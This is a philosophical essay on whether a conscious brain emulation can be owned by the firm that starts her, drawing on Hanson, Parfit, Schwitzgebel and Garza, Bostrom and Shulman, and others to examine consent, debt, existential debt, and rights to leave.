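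Caplan doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious, so he calls the future he predicts a great outcome. If they are conscious, as we are assuming, he is predicting an enormous crime. Neither economist was trying to show that owning emulations is permissible. But Caplan says that a worker's credible threat to quit massively affects who gets the money, and Hanson accepts that some jobs would probably suit slavery, so it matters whether a source person could sign away her copy's right to quit.

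### Who would volunteer

Hanson has one argument about consent, which he makes in *Caplan Debate Status*. The first scans would destroy the brain, so he says that either the first people scanned will see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody will have killed them against their will.

This leaves out people who would volunteer for other reasons. A dying woman might accept an owner because she had no other hope of surviving. Someone else might not care what happened to the copy. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* predicts that some people would consent to being copied with almost no assurances about the copy's treatment, most obviously egoists who don't identify with it. If the scan left such a person alive, she might sign for a fee.

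Hanson concedes that if slavery is legal, one productive enslaved emulation could supply enough copies to fill a whole slave sector, so the firm would need few signatures. It will get them most easily from people who care least about their copies, which is a good reason not to let a signature determine how the copies live.

### Whether the signature binds Nora

If Nora is the source person, she has bound herself. She can't complain that a stranger sold her, and the firm can say that she got something she badly wanted, since the alternative was dying. But she has still sold herself, so Mill's objection applies.

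This view is harder to defend when the firm runs more than one copy. If one Nora wants to stay and another wants to leave, and both are the source person, then she has both confirmed the agreement and rejected it. Kent suggests that future discoveries may persuade us to identify a person with only one successor, even when several function identically. In that case, one signature would bind at most one of a thousand copies, and the firm would have to determine which one.

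If Nora is someone new, the source person has imposed a contract on another person. Two people can't ordinarily create a duty for a third by signing a document, even if the third seems to remember signing it. If a surgeon gave you a perfect memory of your sister taking out a mortgage, you wouldn't owe the bank anything. At most, the source person is like the father in Rousseau's argument, who may accept terms for his child's good but can't give the child away. Hanson's lawyer comes fairly close to this because she asks how the copy would regard its own life, but a source person who sells her copy for a fee does not.

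Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, questions the common belief that any future person must be either us or someone else. Division makes this belief hard to keep. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and both patients wake with her memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be her, and nothing favors one over the other. Parfit concludes that neither is her, but that her relation to each contains what matters in ordinary survival. He thinks much the same about scanning. In his Branch-Line Case, which *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* retells, a machine records the state of all a person's cells and uses the record to re-create him somewhere else, while the original lives on for a few days.

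On this view, the source person has as much reason to care about Nora as about herself next week, so her agreement deserves more respect than an egoist's. It also partly binds Nora. Parfit held that a past commitment binds a later self less as the psychological connections between the two weaken. On the first morning, Nora is about as closely connected to the signer as a person is to who they were the day before. The agreement is therefore almost as binding at first as a promise she had made herself, and becomes less so as she changes. But the firm wants to own her permanently. If it ran her at a thousand times human speed, less than four calendar days would give her ten years in which to change.

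Copying creates another difficulty for the firm. If a woman owes her neighbor $500 and then divides into two people, the neighbor can't collect $500 from each of them. They might split the debt or owe it jointly, and Hanson suggests that lenders could make loans to a whole family of copies. But a firm that runs a thousand Noras under one signature claims an entire working life from each of them, though the signer had only one to offer.

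A participant in *Superintelligence 18* argues that even a dictatorship within a family of copies might be fair if they all agreed to the rules before they split. For example, Nora might agree, before the firm copies her, that one of the resulting Noras will own the other. Since she could turn out to be either, this is fairer than a contract whose signer never has to live under it. But if two strangers tossed a coin to decide which of them became the other's slave, the loser would still be a slave, even though she had an equal chance of winning, and Mill's objection would still apply to her. Another participant points out that copying is a matter of degree, and that copies that start out identical may diverge over the years, so any such family would need a rule about when a member may leave.

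Whichever view is right, the signature is some evidence of what Nora would accept. But once she is running, the firm can ask her, and a refusal would be better evidence than the source person's guess.

### If Nora changes her mind

One of Parfit's examples, quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), seems to support the firm's position. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, because the man who asks will be only his "corrupted later self". He inherits the land, loses his ideals, and asks her to revoke the document. She thinks the man she made the promise to no longer exists, and so can't release her from it.

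A source person could leave similar instructions, telling the firm to ignore Nora if she ever asks to leave. But the Russian was giving up land and would still be free afterward. His wife gained nothing by holding him to the document, whereas the firm would profit from holding Nora to the instructions.

The reasoning also has a problem. If the older Russian is so different from the younger one that he can't release his wife, it is hard to see why the younger man's promises should still bind him. The firm would have to treat Nora as the signer when it wants her to work, but as a different person when she asks for release.

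Suppose instead that Nora is the signer and has changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains that if we literally owe things to ourselves, we also seem to have the power to release ourselves. So if Nora owes the duty to her earlier self, she can release herself from it. The firm will say that she owes the duty to the firm. In an ordinary contract it would be right, since people can't cancel their promises just by changing their minds. But if an employee quits in breach of her contract, English and American courts generally won't order her back to work, though she may have to pay for the loss she causes. So even if Nora breaks a valid promise, the firm may be entitled only to money. It spent $7,300, which she can repay.

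### Four ways to divide control of a person

According to Hanson, to own someone completely is to own three separate rights: control over her pain, her actions and her income. He describes four arrangements, which would work out for Nora roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Who directs Nora's work | Who gets her $40 surplus | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | The firm, with threats of pain | The firm | When the firm chooses |
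| Mixed control | Nora decides many of the details | The firm, less whatever it lets her keep | Perhaps when she has saved enough to buy her freedom |
| Debt | Nora, who also chooses her job and host | The lender gets an agreed part | When she has repaid the loan |
| Ransom | Nora, once she or her friends have bought her rights | Often whoever lent the money to buy them | When they have paid the price |

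Hanson's examples of full control are rowing in a galley and picking cotton on a plantation. Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves, and for people whose jobs needed judgment or gave them chances for sabotage. Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery. He says the other arrangements are closer to what people choose for themselves, and that when they result from free choices "they don't seem strongly objectionable."

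This is reasonable about debt, since people freely take out loans and sell shares of their business income, but much less convincing about mixed control. Hanson notes that free people have often sold this package of rights, but for short periods, and that the harder it is to change jobs, the closer the arrangement comes to slavery. Like the generous owner who took only $1 a day, a firm that gives Nora interesting work and some pocket money keeps its power over her and can return to full control at any time, even if the source person freely chose it because it was kind.

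How much ransom would help Nora depends on the price. A buyer who wanted a 10% return would pay up to $146,000 for the right to her $14,600 a year, so the firm might demand that much to let her go. If she borrowed it at 10%, the interest would take her entire surplus of $14,600 a year, and she would never repay any of the loan. She would be able to choose her job and her host, which is an improvement, but she would be no richer. If the firm asked only for its $7,300 back, the ransom would be an ordinary debt.

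### Repaying $7,300 at $20 a day

Suppose Nora begins with a debt of $7,300, the cost of starting her, and repays $20 a day, which is half her surplus. Ignoring interest, she repays the debt in 365 days, and the firm recovers its money without ever owning her.

The firm may object that it has to cover interest and that some emulations fail. At 10% annual interest, she needs about 20 more days to repay her debt. If one in five emulations never earned anything, each of the other four would have to repay $9,125 to cover the starting costs of all five, which would take 456 days at $20 a day. These are good reasons to make the debt larger, but they don't justify keeping her after she has paid it.

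But a debt can still be harmful. If the firm charged 100% interest a year, Nora's $20 a day would cover only the interest, and she would owe $7,300 forever. Hanson reports that about 0.3% of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly in debt bondage. Nora's loan is different only if the balance falls and she can change jobs and hosts while she pays. If she is someone new, the source person has still burdened her with a debt she didn't choose, although she can pay it off.

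Even if debt were available, a firm might not choose it. Hanson wonders why owners in the American South didn't turn their slaves into debtors. He suggests that credit markets may have failed, but thinks it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replies that the South had well-developed credit markets that made it easier to trade in slaves, which would mean that owners had access to credit and mostly used it to buy slaves.

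### A free emulation can still run out of money

Once Nora has repaid the loan, nobody owns her, but she still needs $60 a day to run. If she loses her job and has no savings, her host will stop running her. In 1994, Hanson predicted that some copies would run out of money and have to be "evicted" from their brains and bodies. So a legally free Nora faces the same danger the firm used to make her sign. If only one host could run her, it could charge her $100 a day and take everything an owner would have taken.

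Hanson expected that the people who came to dominate such a world wouldn't much mind eviction. If another copy carried on, they might see it as hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, doubts that copies would accept being ended so calmly, since each would be fully aware and have its own identity.

A free Nora has some protection that an owned Nora lacks, because she can save. By the day she clears her debt, she could have saved $7,300 from the $20 a day she kept, enough to pay for about 122 days without work. Hanson also points out that a poor emulation can run more slowly and stay free. He expects the cost of running one to be roughly proportional to its speed, so at half speed her savings would last twice as long, although she would still experience only about 122 days. If she could earn 5% a year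 on the money, she would have $365 a year, or $1 a day, to spend on computing. She could then run indefinitely at a sixtieth of normal speed and experience about six days each calendar year.

That would be a meager existence, and a decent society might do more for her. But as long as her host kept its side of the contract, nobody could shut her down for refusing an order. If the firm owned Nora, she couldn't buy even this much safety, because her savings would belong to the firm.

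## Debt to a maker, informed consent and the right to leave, 2006 to 2026

Ownership would trouble Nora much less if she never wanted to leave. A firm might therefore try to make an emulation that is happy to stay, or remind an unhappy one of what she owes the people who started her. Philosophers have discussed both ideas since 2006, mostly for robots and AI systems. Some of their arguments change when the worker is a copy of an adult's brain.

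### Servants who want to serve

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making robots that are persons and are designed to want to do work people dislike. One of his robots gets intense pleasure from clean laundry and arrives at your home hoping to do yours. He agrees that enslaving any person is wrong, whatever they are made of. But he thinks a slave is someone forced to work against their will, and this robot is doing what it likes best.

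The philosopher Mark Walker called such servitude slavery in 2006. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* quotes Walker's example of a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, which is satisfied only when it is looking after one family's children and begs the parents for the chance. The nanny is willing, so by Petersen's definition it isn't a slave. But he also thinks that a person must be able to reconsider her desires. If the nanny reconsiders and wants to stop, anyone who makes it carry on is enslaving it, even by his definition. So if he is right, his argument shows that we may make willing servants, but it doesn't show that we may own them.

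His defense also covers only servants whose makers design them from scratch. He thinks it plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected. Nora wakes with the source person's desires, which probably don't include working for nothing, so on his view it would be wrong for the firm to edit them once she was running. Editing the file beforehand would be just as wrong if Nora is the source person. If she is someone new, his view might allow it, but the firm would no longer be running a faithful emulation, because the source person never had the servile desires.

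Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, disagree with Petersen. They discuss a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and tells diners so. They doubt that it can properly consent, because its makers fixed its values and gave it no real chance to explore others. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, similarly argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. An unedited Nora is better placed than the cow, since she remembers growing up, trying out beliefs and dropping some. If she loves her work, the firm didn't arrange that. But Schwitzgebel and Garza add that "slavery" may be the better word when servants have no realistic way out, and this applies to Nora wherever her values came from.

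### A robot and a magazine subscription

If Nora doesn't want to serve, the firm may answer that she can't complain because she owes it her life. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) calls this the objection from existential debt.

In their example, you build a robot with a fully human range of thought and feeling. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you decide you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as you do, and that you can't kill it for a magazine. You call it ungrateful. You reply that it owes you its life and should be thankful for the time it has had, and that how you spend your money is up to you.

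You might defend killing a robot you built by saying that you would never have built it if you had known you would have to pay $10 a month forever. This defense assumes that people who make a person may kill or subjugate that person whenever they like, as long as the person's existence has been worthwhile overall. A familiar defense of eating meat has the same form. A steer lives happily on lush hills until the rancher kills it for meat. The rancher would not have bred it for any other purpose, and its life has been good, so perhaps the rancher did nothing wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza also imagine a religious woman dying young of cancer who consoles herself that God gave her a good life and she has nothing to resent. She can reasonably think this about her own death, but it would be chilling to hear it from someone who was killing her.

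They aren't sure whether the argument works for the steer, but they think the robot is more like a child. In their example, Ana and Vijay have a son, who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than go on supporting him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would have remained childless if they had known they would be paying for him until he was eighteen. He existed, they say, only on condition that they felt like supporting him, and he had eight good years.

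The robot owner's defense matches the parents' step by step. Almost nobody would accept the parents' defense, so anyone who accepts the owner's has to find a relevant difference between the boy and the robot. Schwitzgebel and Garza have stipulated that there is no psychological difference. In their view, the boy may in some sense owe his existence to his parents, but that is not "a callable debt". Parents take on a responsibility that they can't later give up, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making a being with human feelings and expectations about its future is about as serious and irrevocable.

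The firm might reply that, unlike Ana and Vijay, it decided in advance to stop any Nora who refused to sign. But if Ana and Vijay had agreed before conceiving that they would support a child for only eight years, we would think worse of them. The agreement would have been between the two of them, and the boy would still have had no say in it.

The firm also has a weaker reason to stop Nora than the owner has to kill the robot. Killing the robot would save its owner $10 a month, but Nora brings in $40 a day more than she costs. If the owner may not kill the robot to avoid an expense, it is hard to see how the firm could justify stopping Nora because she won't sign.

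A related argument is that artificial persons have lower moral status because the law treats them as property. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this about as odious as saying the same of human slaves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience don't differ in moral status just because they came into existence in different ways. That principle would also rule out the property argument, and it implies that Nora doesn't matter less than the source person just because a firm started her.

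### What a maker owes an adult

Schwitzgebel and Garza reverse the idea of existential debt. They argue that if we deliberately create a being like the robot, we become responsible for its welfare in a way that we aren't for a stranger's. We must support it, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. Any features we choose for it mustn't condemn it to pointless misery. Someone who buys and launches an AI that another company designed takes on similar obligations. So if the firm sold Nora's file to a customer, the customer couldn't disclaim responsibility for the Nora who woke up.

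They compare an AI's maker to a parent, a god and an employer. A maker resembles a parent when the AI couldn't survive without the maker's support and the maker shapes its character as it grows. A maker with deep control over an AI's mind and surroundings resembles a god. An employer usually owes too little to be a good model, but the comparison might fit if the AI can survive independently and enters the relationship willingly.

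Nora depends on the firm for computing much as a child depends on its parents for food. But the firm didn't raise her, and she wakes with an adult's judgment. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI with mature judgment from the start is unlike a child. This helps the firm in one respect, because Ana and Vijay had nine more years of support ahead of them, while the firm may owe Nora only what parents owe a grown child leaving home: her file, honest information about the world she has woken up in, and enough computing time to find work.

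In another respect, her maturity weakens the firm's position. Parents may stop a nine-year-old from leaving home because nine-year-olds can't look after themselves. Nora can look after herself, or could if someone would host her, so the firm can't claim a parent's authority over her.

Suppose Nora agrees to the firm's terms, as the boy never could. If Ana and Vijay had brought up their son properly and he signed on at twenty-five to crew their boat for wages, they would be his employers as well as his parents. They would no longer owe him free meals, and he could quit. Nora and the firm may become employee and employer in the same way if she willingly takes a job there and could run elsewhere. But she can't survive independently while the firm holds her only file, so the model doesn't fit. Even if it did, the firm would have an employee, not a piece of property. The firm also can't easily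 be both her employer and her owner, because an owner who can edit her mind and pause her at will is much closer to the god, who on this view owes more.

The parental comparison is weakest if Nora is the source person and asked to be emulated. The firm then looks more like a clinic that revived a patient at her own request. One reason for thinking that makers owe something extra is that they alone decided to bring someone into existence, and that reason no longer holds. She may well owe the firm for the service, but that is a debt of $7,300, which the firm can bill her for.

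### An emulation made for work

In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma is a composite emulation, so she has no single source person who could have asked for her or signed on her behalf. OpenMind, the company that made her, plans to sell her labor.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma by creating her, for six reasons taken together. It creates her to use her rather than to love her. It can foresee that it will harm her, mostly for other people's benefit. The harms far exceed those in an ordinary human life. To get one usable Emma, it may have to make and destroy many others. A company has no welfare, so creating her isn't part of a good life for OpenMind, as raising a child may be for a parent. And it can't appeal to reproductive freedom, because it admits that Emma poses a danger to humanity, and guarding against that danger would partly mean restricting her own freedom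 to reproduce.

The point about companies helps answer Nora's firm, which might compare its wish to run its own files with a couple's wish for children. The firm loses $14,600 a year if it can't own Nora, which is not comparable to losing something central to one's life, as a couple who can't have a child may. The other reasons don't all apply as well to Nora. She is presumably about as dangerous as the source person, at least while there is only one of her. And a firm that paid her, treated her decently and let her go would harm her far less than OpenMind harms Emma. So this argument doesn't show that making an emulation for work is always wrong, and Bradley and Saad don't claim that making one ethically is impossible.

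OpenMind may reply that Emma's life is good for her on balance, and that its only realistic alternative was not to create her. The firm defends owning Nora in the same way, and Kavka's couple could give essentially the same defense for selling their child. Bradley and Saad answer this defense in three ways.

First, they doubt that companies would provide lives good enough to outweigh the harm. Free-range farming gives cattle some happiness before slaughter, but many shoppers prefer cheaper meat from animals that had less. Second, even a large benefit doesn't usually cancel a wrong. They quote an example of Schwitzgebel's: if you steal $1,000 from a colleague, you can't excuse it by pointing out that you once supported a large pay increase for her. Adding that you supported the raise only because you planned the theft wouldn't help. Similarly, the firm can't excuse owning Nora by saying that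 it started her only for that purpose.

Third, a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another. OpenMind might give the finished Emma a delightful life, but this would do nothing for the earlier Emmas it had harmed and deleted. Nora's firm would face the same difficulty if it ran a thousand copies and cited the happiest one to justify how it had treated the others.

Bradley and Saad also think that OpenMind exploits Emma when it makes her work. Its engineers could make her cheerful about working for nothing, but she still wouldn't have freely consented, because the company controls her completely and has shaped her attitudes. Paying her would be an improvement, but they argue that depositing a market wage in an account isn't enough. Emma hasn't had an adequate chance to look for other work, she can't readily get at the money, and OpenMind can't guarantee what she will receive once it has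 put her on the market. Paying prisoners and slaves may improve their situation without making it fair. In Nora's case, half of the $40 surplus would be worth little to her if the firm could freeze her account and she couldn't leave the job.

### Consent to what has already happened

OpenMind also hopes that Emma will consent. Bradley and Saad call the main difficulty a start-up problem. The company would need her consent to the process that forms her mind, including her willingness to consent, but she can't give that consent until the process is over. If OpenMind asks her afterwards, it gets subsequent consent from a mind it has shaped.

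They raise three further difficulties. Consent must be informed, but OpenMind can't tell Emma everything, because its safety methods depend on deceiving her. Consent to serious harm that mainly benefits others also requires stronger evidence than consent to ordinary treatment. This is why hospitals question someone offering a kidney to a stranger more closely than someone having a routine procedure. And Emma's mind changes so much during the process that her agreement at one stage doesn't show she would agree at the next.

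The start-up problem is smaller for Nora, whose competence and values come from the source person's life. If the firm doesn't edit them, it can ask her about everything that happens after she wakes. It can't ask her whether to wake her, or whether to make any edits beforehand, unless the source person's answer counts as hers. The firm doesn't need to deceive her, but it may be tempted to, because she can find out about other hosts and emulations only if it lets her.

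The kidney donor comparison applies fully to Nora. Indefinite ownership is a heavy burden on her and mostly benefits the firm, so a quick yes that might be enough for a software update shouldn't be enough for ownership.

### A rule and its limits

Bostrom and Shulman propose that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they say that informed consent doesn't reliably protect AIs, even ones as capable as a human adult. They are particularly concerned that someone may engineer the consent, or that one unusually compliant individual may copy itself until its copies form a huge exploited underclass.

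Hanson's example of investors illustrates the second danger. They could copy the one lawyer in a thousand willing to accept their terms. Even if she is sincere and all her copies agree, they compete with emulations who refused. Those emulations may now have to accept similar terms or go without work. Her consent might waive her own rights, but it doesn't protect the others from this pressure.

Requiring that emulations approve of having been created may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman think we should design and treat AIs so that they are likely to approve, but also that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because its makers might have engineered the approval.

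They also list a possible safeguard against unwise or manipulated changes of mind, which is to let an earlier saved state of a person judge the later one. Before anyone edited Nora, an independent body could store a copy of her. Afterwards it could wake the copy, show her what Nora had become, and let her veto the change. If the edited Nora said she loved being owned and the unedited Nora was appalled, we would have good reason to distrust the edited Nora's answer. But the copy woken to give an opinion is another person, and somebody has to decide what happens to her afterwards.

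### Asking sixty times

Even without editing Nora, a firm can get her agreement by asking often enough. Suppose it wakes her and explains the contract, and she refuses. The firm stops her and restarts her from the same file, with no memory of having refused. If each start has an independent 5% chance of ending in agreement, the chance that she refuses sixty times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the firm has about a 95% chance of getting at least one yes. On average, the first yes comes on the twentieth start.

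Sixty attempts use only $150 of computing if each takes an hour and most of the $7,300 starting cost goes on preparing the file and the machine. The firm can then save the Nora who agreed and make a thousand copies of her, each of whom will remember agreeing.

The starts may not be independent. If an emulation has no randomness, the same file will give the same answer under identical conditions. And if Nora's character determines her answer, sixty attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But the firm can change the conditions by rewording the pitch, choosing a different person to deliver it, and building on whatever came closest to working, so its chances may improve with later attempts.

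The firm may compare running sixty Noras to interviewing sixty people and hiring the three who accept, which wrongs nobody. One answer is that the other fifty-seven people go home, whereas the firm stopped the other fifty-seven Noras. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if someone splits into five nearly identical people and one dies ten minutes later, it seems less of a tragedy than the death of a person who never split. The firm might say the same about a Nora who ran for an hour. But an act can be less of a tragedy and still be a serious wrong. Also, in their example four others carry on with the same memories and plans, while the only Noras who carry on are the ones who gave up their plans by signing. And if all sixty count as one person, she has refused far more often than she has agreed, and the firm is counting only the times she agreed.

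One proposed remedy is a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to it. If the ban covers the firm's method, the firm gets one attempt, and its chance of getting consent stays at 5%.

Whether the ban covers this method depends on its wording. The Nora who objected had heard the terms, and the firm does not want to reload her. It wants to run the original file, which predates her objection. The ban therefore has to cover earlier files from which an objector came. But if it prohibited running those files at all, one refusal would prevent any other Nora from ever being started, even though the Nora who refused had objected to having an owner, not to being alive. A better rule would allow new Noras to be started from the same file, but only if they had a right to leave.

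Another approach is to require the running Nora's consent before anyone resets her. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines rules that AI agents drafted in forty sessions, thirty-five of which produced consent rules. Most of these resemble human rules on personal data or medical treatment, and a Mistral model reproduced the European Union's definition of consent almost word for word. But some clauses require an agent's consent before anyone returns it to an earlier state, merges it with another identity, rewrites its values or terminates it. The agents learned from human writing, so their drafts are poor evidence of what an emulation would want. Still, a rule against forced resets would end the firm's scheme the first time a Nora refused, because the firm would need her permission to stop her and go back to the original file.

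Several of the drafted clauses also give an agent the right to return to an earlier state, a right for which *Can AI agents make law?* finds no equivalent in human law. If Nora were owned, she could use such a right to go back to the day before she signed. She would lose every memory since then, but the firm would have to explain why the contract binds someone who has no memory of reading or signing it.

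### Leaving for storage

A right to leave is usually a right to go somewhere else, but if the firm is the only host that can run Nora, she can leave only by ceasing to run.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) gives one reason to think this needn't be as bad as death. It distinguishes a possible right of AI persons to continued existence, which would include protection from permanent deletion, from a right to liberty, the right to be active in the world. A temporary pause that preserves a system's state infringes only liberty, which governments already restrict through quarantine and imprisonment, subject to due process. The firm might say that if Nora declines to sign, she loses only her liberty, since her file is safe.

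But a government has to justify a quarantine by a competing right, such as other people's safety, while the firm wants Nora's earnings. A quarantine also ends, whereas Nora might never be restarted.

A right to leave for storage would still be worth something. If it were a right to stop permanently, with a ban on reloading, Nora could escape a miserable life through death, as Locke's captive could, and the firm couldn't undo her decision.

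It would also give her some bargaining power. The firm loses $40 a day when she stops, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to keep her content. This works only if the firm can't replace her. If it can start another Nora from the original file for a few dollars, her leaving would cost it almost nothing.

The right to leave wouldn't make Nora's staying a sign that the terms are acceptable. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes Cam, a sixty-year-old who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since graduating there in the 1980s and enjoys the job. Schwitzgebel says that an employee like this implicitly goes on choosing the work, unless someone has wrongly trapped him in it. We can learn something about the job from Cam's forty years in the cafeteria because he could have taken another one. If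 Nora can leave only for storage, her staying is evidence only that she prefers her present life to not running, and she might also stay under a much worse contract.

### Somewhere else to run

Another host would change this more than any promise from the firm. Suppose Nora could earn the same $100 a day elsewhere, would find the work equally pleasant, and cares only about how much she keeps. The most that the firm can take from her then depends on what would happen if she left:

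| If Nora leaves | What she keeps per day after leaving | The most the firm can take per day before she gains by leaving |
|---|---:|---:|
| She goes into storage | $0, and she doesn't run | $40 |
| Another host charges $80 a day | $20 | $20 |
| Another host charges $60 a day | $40 | $0 |

If a host charges her only what her computing costs, the firm can't keep any of her surplus unless it offers her something in return, such as better equipment or more interesting work. This is true even if the firm is no kinder than before. She also no longer risks her life by refusing an order, so if she stays, we can conclude roughly the same about her as about Cam.

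But a host will want money on the first day, and Nora may not find work until later. If finding work takes two months, her computing will cost $3,600 in that time. A Nora who refuses the contract in her first hour will have saved nothing from wages, and she is the one who most needs to be able to leave. So someone would have to set the money aside before she woke, and someone other than the firm would have to hold it.

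A government might instead guarantee computing time to every emulation. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net would soon require limits on copying, since people can make digital minds quickly and cheaply. If a firm started a thousand Noras and released them all, the public would pay $60,000 a day, or $21.9 million a year, until the emulations found work.

It would be simpler to make whoever starts an emulation pay the deposit. For Nora, this would raise the firm's outlay from $7,300 to $10,900, which her surplus would cover in about nine months instead of six. The added cost might discourage firms from starting barely profitable emulations, but it wouldn't discourage this firm from starting Nora unless she was worth starting only if she couldn't leave.

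Moving a file usually means copying it, which also complicates leaving. Bostrom and Shulman think that a transfer from one computer to another can satisfy a person's interest in survival, and that it needn't be objectionable if the person consents. But if the firm sends Nora's file to a new host and also keeps it, one Nora wakes up free and the firm can start another, who will remember asking to leave and find that she is still there. To let Nora leave, the firm would have to delete its own copies or give her control of them.

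Nobody outside the firm could easily tell whether it had done so, since a mind can run on a private computer without anyone else knowing. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run such minds, including privately owned machines. They suggest that a digital mind could inspect the firm's computers, report any crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. If the inspector were an emulation, it would need a right to leave as well.
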